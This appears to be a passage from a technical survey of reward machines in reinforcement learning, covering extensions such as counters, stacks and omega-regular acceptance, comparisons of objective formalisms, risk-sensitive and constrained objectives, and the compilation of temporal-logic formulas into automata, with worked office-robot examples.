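The product is larger than the original environment, with |S| × (|U| + |F|) states. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses a version of the office with 15 × 11 = 165 squares. With the coffee reward machine above, the product has 165 × 3 = 495 states. The agent makes no decisions in terminal states, so a Q-table for four moves has 165 × 2 × 4 = 1,320 entries, compared with 660 without the machine. The coffee-and-mail task needs four non-terminal machine states (neither, coffee only, mail only, both) and 2,640 entries.

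### What a finite machine can and cannot distinguish

One machine state is enough for any Markov reward, because the full definition allows that state to return any function of (s, a, s′). With more states, a machine can give the same transition different rewards after different histories, provided that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish those histories. The coffee task needs only one expression. If c, o and d stand for coffee, office and decoration squares, and n for an unmarked square, the agent earns 1 exactly when its history matches `(n|o)* c (n|c)* o`. This means that the agent has just reached the office for the first time since getting coffee and has never stepped on a decoration.

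This covers a good deal of what designers ask for:

- **Order.** The agent must reach the coffee station before the office.
- **Alternatives.** In a Minecraft-like world, the agent makes a bridge by getting iron and wood in either order and then using a factory. Policy sketches, an earlier way of describing such tasks, forced the designer to pick one order.
- **Loops.** The agent patrols four rooms A, B, C and D again and again, with a reward for every round.
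- **Prohibitions.** The episode ends without reward if the agent steps on a decoration.

A reward machine cannot count without bound, as the coffee backlog showed, because it has finitely many states. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid task in which the agent has to see the letter A some number of times, then B once, then C exactly as often as it saw A. Suppose that a machine with k states could reward this task correctly. The counts of A from 0 to k are k + 1 different counts, so at least two of them, say i and j, must leave the machine in the same state. If the agent then sees B once and C i times, the machine gives the same rewards in both cases, although only the agent that saw A i times has completed the task.

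The proof depends on having no limit on how many times the agent can see A. If the agent can see A at most 100 times, about 200 machine states are enough, half to count up and half to count down. A maximum episode length always imposes such a limit. So in episodic training, the objection to a plain reward machine is usually that it would be enormous, and much less often that it does not exist.

### Shorter descriptions of large machines

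Two extensions reduce a machine's size without changing what it can express. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022), one machine can call another, as a program calls a subroutine. For example, in a crafting world, the machine for making a book calls the machines for making paper and leather, in either order. A call stack records where to resume when a called machine finishes. A machine cannot call itself, either directly or through other machines.

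They prove that every such hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, but that the flat one can be exponentially larger. For example, if the lowest machine requires two events in sequence and each machine above it calls the one below twice, ten machines with three states each describe a task of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 events. A flat machine needs a state for each event. The hierarchy helps when the agent learns to make paper once and reuses that policy wherever the subtask appears. It does not shrink the product by itself, because the agent's state now includes the call stack, which can take just as many values.

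The number of states also explodes when the agent may complete subtasks in any order, because a plain machine needs a state for every subset of completed subtasks, or 2ᴺ states for N subtasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that collects boxes and takes them to a station. With ten boxes, there are 1,024 subsets and more than 3.6 million possible orders. The paper's numeric reward machine replaces the subsets with a variable that counts the remaining boxes. The machine's input records only whether the count has just fallen, reached its goal or done neither.

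The numeric machine is a shorthand for the designer, and the agent cannot learn from it directly. The machine stays in the same state whether nine boxes remain or two, so the agent would keep overwriting what it learned about one stage with what it learned about another. Software first has to unfold the numeric machine into an ordinary one, which brings back the 2ᴺ states. The variables must also be discrete and bounded, and they may only decrease. To avoid the explosion of states during learning, Levina and colleagues label each machine state with the subtasks that remain, merge states with the same label, then split them again by subtask. The agent learns one policy for each box, one for the station, and a separate rule for choosing what to do next.

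An earlier design, *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024), bases rewards on the distance to a target. One variant gives a fixed reward r whenever the distance falls and a larger reward R on arrival. Moving away carries no penalty, so an agent one step from the target can step back and forth forever and collect r every second step. With γ = 0.9, this is worth about 4.7r, so the agent will prefer it to arriving unless R is larger.

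### Counters and stacks

Bester and colleagues add counters to the machine. Each transition can increase or decrease a counter by a fixed amount and can test whether the counter is zero. A machine with two non-terminal states can then solve the letter task. In the first state, every A adds 1 to the counter. B moves the machine to the second state, where every C subtracts 1, and the agent earns its reward when the counter returns to zero. Tracking the coffee backlog, which the finite automaton could not do, takes one state and one counter that goes up with each request and down with each rewarded delivery.

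A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, so in theory the gain is as large as it could be. Bester and colleagues stress that the automaton need not become more complicated, since any reward machine has a counting equivalent with the same number of states and transitions. The product still grows, however, because the agent has to take the counter values into account. If a counter can rise by at most 1 per step in episodes of 100 steps, one counter multiplies the number of product states by about 100 and two counters by about 10,000. For the letter task, the counter makes the task easier to write down but leaves the agent with about as much to learn as the 200-state machine does.

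A stack holds a sequence of symbols, and the machine can read and remove only the top one. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its use with a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and return by exactly the path it took. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, it checks that each move is the opposite of the top symbol and removes that symbol. If the agent went right, right and up, it has to return down, left and left. Stack machines recognise the deterministic context-free languages, a class that includes properly nested brackets. They can express more than machines with one counter and less than machines with two.

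With four directions and paths of up to ten moves, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks, and the size of the product is multiplied by that number if the agent sees the whole stack. But the agent may not need to see all of it. In the maze, the top symbol alone determines the next move back, and it has only five possible values (four directions or empty). Varricchione and colleagues tested agents in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares. The agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in all three. The agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze, as did one of two agents with a counting machine. The other counting-machine agent never learned it.

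The result for counters is partly an artefact. The counting machine had to store the path as one very large number, built up by repeated addition, and the experimenters cut episodes off at a limit on computing time. But programming explains only part of the inefficiency. Varricchione and colleagues show that, for a closely related task, any counting machine needs a number of counter settings that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. On the letter task, where a counter is the natural tool, the best counting agent did about as well as the best stack agent.

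Hiding most of the stack can also lead the agent to worse decisions. Suppose a courier has to visit a clothing shop and then a shopping mall, in a town with several of each. The best clothing shop may be the one nearest a mall, but a courier that sees only the next stop can't take that into account. In such a delivery task, hierarchical agents that saw the top two stack symbols learned faster than those that saw only one. One test for whether the top few symbols are enough requires first solving the full product, with a limit on the height of the stack.

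The stack can help neural networks too. In a continuous environment, an agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then reproduce their parities in reverse order. On the larger of two maps, a network with access to the machine completed the task consistently, while a recurrent network, which has its own memory, did not learn it. The recurrent network had to learn the rules of the task from rewards alone, so the comparison measures the benefit of having those rules as well as the benefit of the stack.

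### Rewards that vary by chance

In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) replace the number on each transition with a probability distribution. The transitions stay deterministic. In their example, an agent picks up equipment, digs for gold or platinum and takes what it finds to market. An ordinary reward machine might give 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but real proceeds vary with the purity of the ore and the market price.

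This extension adds very little for an agent that already has the machine. Corazza and colleagues prove that two stochastic machines lead to the same optimal policy if their expected rewards match on every step, so a designer can replace each distribution with its average. (The proof concerns expected return, whereas a risk-averse agent would also care about the spread.) The extension is useful when the agent has to infer the machine from the rewards it receives, because methods designed for exact rewards either find no machine that fits noisy data or produce a huge one that fits the noise.

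The remedy works only if the noise has a known bound and the rewards remain distinguishable within it. It does not cover a case where one transition gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives one between 0 and 1, because a reward of 0.15 could have come from either, even though their averages differ.

### Tasks that never end

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) starts with a version of the patrol task in which a robot has to visit four corner rooms over and over, but a loose electrical wire blocks the direct route from A to B. The robot can go the long way round and retrace its steps, or it can try to fix the wire. Trying to fix the wire permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens the direct route.

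If each completed round earns a reward, the risky policy has the higher expected discounted return because its shorter rounds outweigh the danger. Discounting led the delivery robot in the first section to take a risky shortcut in the same way.

An omega-regular reward machine adds accepting transitions, as in a Büchi automaton. The agent first maximises the probability of passing through these transitions infinitely often, then maximises the discounted reward among the policies that achieve that maximum. If completing a round is the accepting transition, the safe policy ranks higher because it completes rounds infinitely often with probability 1, compared with 0.8 for the other policy. The reward can still favour some safe policies over others, such as those that collect the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot.

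The first problem is that there may be no best policy. Suppose that an agent can do a or b on each step, earns 1 for each a and nothing for b, and must do b infinitely often. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, doing a for a thousand steps and b from then on gives a return of about 99.996. Switching after ten thousand steps gives slightly more, and longer delays bring the return closer to 100, which the agent can reach only by never doing b. The agent therefore has to settle for a nearly optimal policy, which may put off the required behaviour for a very long time.

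A second difficulty arises in learning, where Hahn and colleagues turn the two levels into ordinary rewards by giving the accepting condition a large weight. How large it must be depends on the environment, as it did for the lexicographic goals above. They tested the method using tabular Q-learning on nine products of at most 1,254 states, which is enough to check it but provides little evidence about large problems.

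The wire example is also weaker evidence against plain reward machines than it seems, because discounting causes much of the failure. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every omega-regular objective has a plain reward machine for which any policy that maximises long-run average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective. A reward function without a machine cannot always achieve this, even with average reward.

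### Guards in place of propositions

All the machines so far need someone to write a labelling function for each environment, and common reinforcement learning software does not support such functions. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines remove the need for a labelling function by using transitions with guards, which are formulas about the raw state. For example, the guard 3 ≤ x < 4 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where x and y are the agent's coordinates, might replace the proposition "office" in an ordinary machine.

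Two conditions make such a machine well defined. Guards that lead from one machine state to different successors must never hold together, and in every machine state some guard must hold for any possible input. Krug and Neider use linear arithmetic over real numbers, for which software can check both conditions automatically. The product works as before, with the guard in the role of the labels, and tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy. (Zhou and Li had already used the name "symbolic reward machine" for a different design, in which guards can inspect the entire trajectory.)

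Symbolic machines still have finite memory, so they cannot count without limit unless the environment's own state keeps the count. Their guards read only the state the agent has reached, and each transition outputs a fixed number, so they cannot express the running robot's penalty on force unless the state happens to include it. The larger limitation is that somebody still has to define what counts as the office. In a grid, two intervals are enough. If the raw state is a camera image, the guard would have to be a formula over thousands of pixels. A trained detector is more realistic, but it is again a labelling function.

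## Several goals, risk and possibility: what a reward machine repairs and what it does not

A reward machine lets the reward depend on past events, but the agent still maximises an expected sum of rewards. Along any trajectory ξ, the discounted rewards add up to one number, the return f(ξ), and a policy's value is the average of f(ξ) over the trajectories it produces. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, place reward machines inside a broader class of objectives, which can assign any number to each trajectory and rank policies by the average. No reward machine, even one with counters or stacks, can therefore express an objective outside this class.

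### A coin toss that no machine prefers

Suppose a robot acts only once. Action a delivers a coffee to office A, and action b delivers one to office B. The designer applies the max-min rule to the expected deliveries, so a policy's score is the expected number of deliveries to the worse-served office. Let x and y be the numbers that a reward machine gives to the two possible trajectories.

| Policy | Expected for A | Expected for B | Max-min score | Value under the machine |
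|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 1 | 0 | 0 | x |
| always b | 0 | 1 | 0 | y |
| fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (x + y)/2 |

The average of two numbers cannot exceed both of them, so no machine ranks the toss first. Extra machine states do not help, because the robot makes its only decision before anything has happened. The problem remains even if the designer cares only about the best policy, because setting x equal to y makes both the toss and "always a" optimal.

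Memory helps only if the designer wants balance within each run. If the robot acts twice, a reward machine can record the first action and give a reward of 1 if the second differs.

Subramani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two other objectives. The first requires only that a chosen outcome occur with probability at least 0.5. If the outcome is a delivery to office A, "always a" and the toss should tie, and both should rank above "always b". But if x is larger than y, the toss is worth less than "always a", and if x equals y, all three policies tie. The second objective comes from regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term that depends on how the policy spreads its probability over actions. If the term penalises randomness and both actions earn the same reward, the toss ranks below both pure choices. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms reward randomness instead,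 to keep the agent exploring, which ranks the toss above both. Neither ranking is possible when the toss's value is an average of the values of the two pure choices.

Subramani and colleagues wonder whether there is much to gain from going beyond the broader class. They point out that when only finitely many trajectories are possible, and the designer judges policies only by the trajectories they produce, any ranking outside that class must violate continuity or independence, two of the axioms of expected utility. Their doubt seems reasonable for the threshold objective but less convincing for the two offices, since drawing lots is a common and defensible way to allocate one thing that two people want equally.

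### A machine that pays the square root

A reward machine can partly capture risk aversion by keeping a running total of past reward, which is enough to correct the earlier choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The machine's state is the number of units the agent has collected, from 0 to 11. Each payoff raises this count by its amount but gives no reward. When the episode ends, the machine gives a reward equal to the square root of the count. Without discounting, the expected reward is √5 ≈ 2.24 for the sure option and ½√11 ≈ 1.66 for the gamble, so the agent takes the sure 5.

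The agent needs the count for its decisions as well as for its reward. Suppose it has collected 20 units when the same choice comes up. The sure option now gives √25 = 5 and the gamble gives ½√31 + ½√20 ≈ 5.02 on average, so the agent should gamble. Gambling becomes the better choice once the agent has 11 units. Skalse and Abate use this dependence on past earnings to give the intuition behind their theorem on risk aversion. A Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past, but a risk-averse agent may have to take the past into account.

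Like the coffee backlog, the count needs a bound because a machine with finitely many states cannot distinguish every possible total. Limiting the episode's length and the size of each payoff is enough to bound it. Without those limits, the designer can cap the count, say at 100, but then the agent has no reason to collect a 101st unit.

Payoffs must also take finitely many values. Tracking totals from 0 to 11 in steps of 0.1 takes 111 states. Discounting the payoffs before adding them can require far more. With a payoff of 0 or 1 on each of 20 steps, there are 21 possible undiscounted totals but, for γ = 0.9, more than a million discounted ones. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the same obstacle in work by Bäuerle and Ott, who in 2011 converted a risk-averse problem with discounting into an ordinary MDP by enlarging the state. The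 enlarged state is continuous, which makes exact computation intractable. Rounding is the obvious remedy, but it introduces a small error.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating an objective. In their comparison, an environment consists of finitely many states and actions, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states, but no reward. An objective ranks all stationary policies in that environment, with ties allowed. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they either proved that this relation holds or gave a counterexample. They drew the results as a Hasse diagram, in which each formalism can express everything below it. The table lists the formalisms from the top of the diagram down. J₁, …, Jₖ are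 again the expected returns of k separate rewards.

| Formalism | What determines a policy's rank | Directly below |
|---|---|---|
| Policy orderings | any ranking, written out in full | nothing |
| Functions from policies | any number for each policy | policy orderings |
| Rankings of return vectors (three equivalent formalisms) | any ranking of the vectors (J₁, …, Jₖ) | policy orderings |
| Functions of return vectors (three equivalent formalisms) | f(J₁, …, Jₖ) | functions from policies; rankings of return vectors |
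| Functions from trajectories (three equivalent formalisms) | the average of f(ξ) | functions of return vectors |
| Regularised reward | expected return plus a term for the action probabilities | functions of return vectors |
| Nonlinear reward | f(J) for a single expected return J | functions of return vectors |
| Reward machines | expected discounted return, with memory | functions from trajectories |
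| LTL | satisfaction probability | functions from trajectories |
| Limit-average reward | long-run average reward per step | functions from trajectories |
| Markov reward | expected discounted return | reward machines; regularised reward; nonlinear reward |

The max-min rule is a function of return vectors because it takes the minimum after averaging. A reward machine whose reward is the smaller of two counts is still a function of trajectories, since it takes the minimum within each trajectory, before averaging.

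Reward machines, LTL, limit-average reward, regularised reward and nonlinear reward are mutually incomparable, meaning that for any two of them, each can express a ranking of policies that the other cannot. For example, limit-average reward cannot distinguish two policies that take different routes and then settle into the same loop, because the steps before the loop don't affect a long-run average. LTL can distinguish them with a formula such as "eventually pass through room A".

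A reward machine can favour policies that try all three of the available actions over policies that leave one out. A function of a single expected return cannot. If the three actions have different rewards, the middle reward is a weighted average of the other two, so always taking the middle action has the same expected return as some mixture of all three. (If two actions have the same reward, the function cannot tell whether the policy uses one of them or both.)

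Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the equivalences in the diagram hold only in theory. One proof picks rewards so that every possible trajectory has a different return, then applies a function that recovers the trajectory from the return. This requires infinite precision and, with 100 possible transitions, a discount factor below 0.01. Another proof uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. In the office with 165 squares and four moves, that would be 108,900 rewards.

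The restriction to stationary policies matters more for reward machines, because their purpose is to reward behaviour that depends on the past. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose between two actions for their first step. One then alternates between the actions, and the other repeats its first action for ever. At every step, both agents take each action with probability 0.5, so their discounted visit counts are identical. A machine that rewards each change of action can distinguish them, whereas no ranking based on visit counts can. Subramani and colleagues note that reward machines therefore express some rankings of history-dependent policies that formalisms near the top of the diagram cannot. All their counterexamples carry over to history-dependent policies, but only some of their positive results do, and their table for this case is still incomplete.

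### Where reward machines and LTL differ

The example that LTL cannot handle has one state and three actions, a, b and c. The designer wants "always a" to rank above "always b", and "always b" above "always c". A one-state reward machine produces this ranking by giving rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions respectively. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single trajectory, and an LTL formula is either true or false of that trajectory, so the formula can sort such policies into at most two classes.

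In the opposite direction, suppose a guard robot can stay at its post or leave for good, and its objective is the formula G post, "always at the post". A robot that never leaves satisfies the formula with probability 1. A robot that leaves with a fixed probability α > 0 on each step, however small, will eventually leave, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. No reward machine with discounting can reproduce this jump. If each step at the post earns 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot that never leaves has a return of 100, the one with α = 0.001 has about 91, and the one with α = 0.0001 has about 99. Changing the rewards doesn't help, because a discounted return depends almost entirely on a finite number of steps, and a robot with a small enough α is unlikely to leave within them.

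The limit to two classes is probably the more serious weakness for a designer, because the jump arises only over infinite time. A robot that leaves its post with probability one in a billion per step will almost certainly still be there after a million steps, yet under the formula, it ranks the same as a robot that leaves at once.

Other texts treat reward machines as able to do whatever temporal logic does, because they compare the two by which finite sequences earn a reward. *Skill Machines* (2022) relies on a 2019 result by Camacho and colleagues that reward machines can encode the regular fragments of temporal logic. That result does not cover how the expected return ranks policies. *Skill Machines* assumes a deterministic environment so that the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

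The reduction to long-run average reward in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also covers random environments. It preserves the optimal policies but is not guaranteed to preserve the whole ranking. Average reward is enough for the guard robot, which earns 1 per step in the long run if it never leaves and 0 otherwise. These results don't contradict the diagram, because "more expressive" means different things in the two. A designer should check which meaning is intended before relying on either.

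### Putting one goal first

Lexicographic goals are even harder to express. Subramani and colleagues prove that, in some environments, no assignment of a single number to each policy can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of expected returns. Suppose the first-priority return, J₁, can take any value between 0 and 1, and the second-priority return, J₂, can still vary at each of those values. Policies with the same J₁ would then span a range of scores, and the ranges for different values of J₁ could not overlap. Each range would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are more values of J₁ than rational numbers, so no such scoring exists.

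*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the rewards separate. Its method first keeps the policies whose J₁ is within a tolerance ε₁ of the best. Among these, it keeps the ones whose J₂ is within ε₂ of the best that remains, and so on down the list. Zero tolerances give the strict lexicographic optimum. A positive tolerance is useful because an agent's estimates are noisy, and under a strict comparison a meaningless difference in the first goal would always determine which policy is chosen.

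The tolerance also lets the designer set directly how much of the first goal the agent may give up. With a weighted sum, that amount depends on the scale of the other reward. In the earlier example with a safety weight of 1,000, raising the maximum reward for speed from 10 to 100 raises the extra risk the agent may accept from one percentage point to ten. The paper gives value-based and policy-based algorithms. For policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, it also defines a local version, which compares a policy only with others that have similar parameters, so a policy can pass this test and still be far from the best one.

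For tasks that never end, the omega-regular reward machines of Hahn and colleagues rank objectives in lexicographic order, with satisfaction of the formula first and discounted reward second. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) replaces the discounted reward with a long-run average. It proves that, for any margin ε, a suitable reward machine has optimal policies whose average reward is within ε of the lexicographic best.

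The theorem holds for communicating environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and for absolute liveness formulas, which can still be satisfied whatever happened earlier. "Always eventually visit the charger" is such a formula. Under these conditions, the highest achievable probability of satisfaction is either 0 or 1. If the agent can satisfy the formula at all, it can always reach the part of the environment where it does so, and nothing that happens on the way prevents satisfaction. The agent therefore never has to accept a slightly lower probability of satisfaction to get a much larger reward.

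These conditions exclude many cases where designers most want a strict priority. "Never step on a decoration" is not an absolute liveness formula, because one bad step violates it permanently. A building where the robot can wreck itself is not a communicating environment.

### One machine for each goal

A designer can also run several reward machines at once and track their returns separately. In the coffee example, one machine rewards deliveries to office A and another rewards deliveries to office B. The coin toss then has expected returns of (0.5, 0.5), which the designer can compare with (1, 0) and (0, 1) using the max-min rule. The product has to include the state of every machine, so three machines of four states each can multiply its size by 64.

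*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this construction for several agents. It turns each LTLf objective into an automaton and combines the automata into one that runs alongside the environment. Each automaton gives a reward only at the end of the episode, depending on whether its formula is true. A theorem links the expected return for each objective to the probability of satisfying it, so the returns can serve as satisfaction probabilities.

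The agent still needs a way to improve a combination of returns. Skalse and Abate propose following the gradient of any smooth function U(J₁, …, Jₖ), but have not built the algorithm. In the coffee example, let p be the probability of delivering to office A, so that the returns are p and 1 − p, and let U be their product, which is largest when the two are equal. At p = 0.9, a small increase in B's return raises U nine times as much as the same increase in A's return. The agent therefore behaves as if deliveries to B were worth 0.9 and deliveries to A only 0.1, and p falls. The weights change with the policy and become equal at p = 0.5, so the agent stops at the toss, which no fixed pair of weights can single out.

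Even with several rewards, some sets of acceptable policies cannot be described by requiring each of a policy's returns to reach a given threshold. Subramani and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Miura on tasks that set such thresholds.

### Budgets and bad outcomes

Constrained problems also involve a coin toss. In the earlier energy example, the robot had a budget of 10 units on average and three plans. Plan A delivered 1 cup for 10 units, plan B delivered 5 cups for 11, and plan C delivered nothing for 9. A standard method charges the agent a price λ for energy:

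score = cups − λ · (energy − 10)

When the penalty is below 2.5, plan B scores highest but exceeds the budget. When it is above 2.5, plan C scores highest but delivers no coffee. At exactly 2.5, B and C both score 2.5 and A scores 1, so the agent is indifferent between B, C and any mixture of the two. Of these options, only the mixture that picks B and C with equal probability uses exactly 10 units.

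An algorithm that raises the penalty when the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent stays under budget will push the agent back and forth between B and C. The average of all the policies it passes through can approach the right mixture, even though the last one may be pure B. An engineer who deploys only the final network could therefore get a robot that exceeds its budget every day. The method also works on the product MDP, so the designer can place a budget on an event that only a reward machine can detect, such as a delivery that nobody ordered. Skalse and Abate name a 2019 algorithm by Tessler and colleagues as one that handles constrained objectives.

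Conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, needs both a counting machine and a search. For a total reward X, its standard formula is

CVaR(X) = max over c of { c − E[max(c − X, 0)] / τ }

For a fixed c, the expectation is an average over trajectories, so a counting machine can give a reward of −max(c − X, 0)/τ at the end of the episode and an ordinary algorithm can maximise it. A search over c then completes the optimisation. With τ = 0.5, the sure 5 scores 5 and the gamble on 11 scores 0, because the worse half of the gamble's outcomes return 0. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) adds a budget variable to the state for this bookkeeping.

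*Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an overview of the field, notes that part of an optimal risk-sensitive policy may not be optimal by itself. The Bellman equation relies on each part being optimal, so the extra variable is necessary. Once the state includes the budget, the equation holds again for each fixed c.

Caution about rare outcomes requires more data. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over K episodes. With S states and A actions, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret growing more slowly than √(SAK/τ). For τ = 0.05, an agent therefore needs about 20 times as many episodes as a risk-neutral one to reach the same average shortfall. Their algorithm matches this rate under a continuity assumption, but without it the guarantee requires about 400 times as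 many episodes. They round the rewards to keep the computation efficient.

These bounds apply to small, tabular state spaces, which can include the product of an environment and a small reward machine. There are fewer guarantees for neural networks, and *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* criticises the gradient-based methods for getting stuck in local optima and converging slowly.

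The caution may still be worthwhile, because a policy that does well on conditional value-at-risk also has some protection against an inaccurate simulator. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that this measure equals the expected cost under the worst model errors within a fixed error budget. The paper also gives an approximate planning algorithm with error bounds, and numerical experiments that support the theory.

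### Being able to return

Memory does not solve the problem of the door that may lock behind the robot. If the robot enters a storeroom and stays there, and the labels are the same whether or not the door has locked, every reward machine and every LTL formula treats the two cases the same way.

Branching-time logics can express the difference. *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (2025) explains that LTL expresses properties of a single possible future, while computation tree logic (CTL) adds quantifiers over futures. A means "on every path" and E means "on some path". The formula AG EF start requires that, from every point on every path, some path leads back to the start. It is true if the robot can open the storeroom door from the inside and false if the door locks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that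 a larger logic, CTL*, contains both LTL and CTL.

Using such a formula as an objective requires deciding which paths count. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) adds probabilities to the logic. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) interprets PCTL formulas over Markov chains, and an MDP becomes a Markov chain once the policy is fixed. But if a robot's policy is to stay in an unlocked storeroom, that chain contains no path back, although the robot could leave at any moment. For an "able to" task, the quantifier has to range over everything the agent could do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) comes closer, because it replaces the path quantifiers with operators for what an agent has a strategy to achieve.

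"Some path" is also a weak requirement, since a path with a probability of one in a million is enough to satisfy it. A designer would more likely ask for a reliable way back. Let h(s) be the highest probability, under any policy, of reaching the start from state s. It obeys a Bellman equation with h = 1 at the start:

h(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′)

The requirement could then be that the agent never enters a state where h is below 0.95. If the robot can drive down a ramp but has only a 60 per cent chance of getting up again before its battery dies, EF start is true at the bottom but this stricter requirement fails. The second Q-function in Skalse and Abate's sketch could estimate h. Until that estimate is accurate, the reward for the main task is wrong in places, and the agent may have to get stuck a few times to learn where that can happen.

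There is little evidence so far that agents can learn from branching-time objectives. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) answers questions about a planner's choices by checking CTL formulas against the tree of options the planner has searched, but it does not use the formulas as goals. In *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) infer formulas from examples of a system's behaviour, and remark that research on learning temporal properties has mostly dealt with linear logics.

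*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* chooses LTL partly because the probability of satisfying an LTL formula is a natural quantity for the agent to maximise. Each trajectory either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, whereas no single trajectory can show that the CTL formula AG EF start is true.

The closest working examples come from research on side effects, which Skalse and Abate count as modal. They cite algorithms by Krakovna and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues, among others. These algorithms penalize an agent for losing options, such as the ability to reach certain states, but do not give it a formula to satisfy.

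## From temporal logic to automaton to reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numeric reward after every step, which a temporal logic formula does not provide. The usual method, as Alur and colleagues describe it, is to translate the formula into an automaton, form the product of the automaton and the environment, and define rewards on that product. These steps are nearly mechanical for tasks that end. Tasks that never end need a different kind of automaton, and researchers took several attempts to find suitable rewards for them.

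### Compiling a formula by hand

Suppose the office robot has to fetch both the coffee and the mail, in either order, without ever stepping on a decoration. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the LTLf formula is:

F coffee ∧ F mail ∧ G ¬decoration

One way to turn it into an automaton is progression, which Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, trace to Bacchus and Kabanza. After each step, progression replaces the formula with whatever the remaining steps still have to satisfy. For simple propositions p and q, the rules are short:

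- F p becomes true if p holds now, and otherwise stays F p.
- G p stays G p if p holds now, and otherwise becomes false.
- p U q becomes true if q holds, stays p U q if only p holds, and otherwise becomes false.
- X p becomes p.

Each distinct formula that the rewriting produces is a state of the automaton. If no square has two labels, there are five.

| State: what remains | after coffee | after mail | after decoration | after none | True if the episode stops here? |
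|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: F coffee ∧ F mail ∧ G ¬decoration | u₁ | u₂ | dead | u₀ | no |
| u₁: F mail ∧ G ¬decoration | u₁ | u₃ | dead | u₁ | no |
| u₂: F coffee ∧ G ¬decoration | u₃ | u₂ | dead | u₂ | no |
| u₃: G ¬decoration | u₃ | u₃ | dead | u₃ | yes |
| dead: false | dead | dead | dead | dead | no |

The only accepting state is u₃. To get a reward machine, the designer keeps the transitions and decides where to put the rewards. This takes some care because the robot reaches u₃ as soon as it has both items, but the formula can still become false if the robot breaks a decoration afterwards.

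The most faithful choice is a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the machine is in u₃. This needs a proposition that marks the end, and the agent receives nothing until then. Rewarding the agent on arrival in u₃ and ending the episode there gives earlier feedback but changes the task, because decorations no longer matter once the robot has both items. A third option is to give a reward of 1 on arrival in u₃ and subtract 1 if the machine later moves to the dead state. Without discounting, the return is then 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. With γ = 0.9, however, a robot that breaks a decoration ten steps after finishing its errands still keeps about 0.65 of the reward.

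### How large the automaton gets

N errands in any order need 2ᴺ live states, as in the box-collecting task, but other formulas need many more. For example, a robot at a reception desk reads an n-bit code from each visitor's badge during the day, then reads one last badge at closing time. The formula is true if the last code appeared earlier in the day. LTLf can express this by comparing codes bit by bit, in a formula whose length grows roughly as n². A deterministic automaton, however, has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible codes have appeared, so it needs at least one state for each of the 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of codes. There are 256 such sets for three-bit codes and more than four billion for five-bit codes.

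This growth, called doubly exponential, is the worst case for LTLf. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) cites the same worst case for translating LTL into one common type of deterministic automaton over infinite sequences.

The automata in published experiments are far smaller. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) tests 21 problems with automata of 1 to 25 states. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has one of the larger examples, in which a robot must repeatedly check on a baby, return to its charger in between, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby wakes. The formula has six clauses and compiles to an automaton with 47 states. On a grid of 20 squares, the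 product has 940 states.

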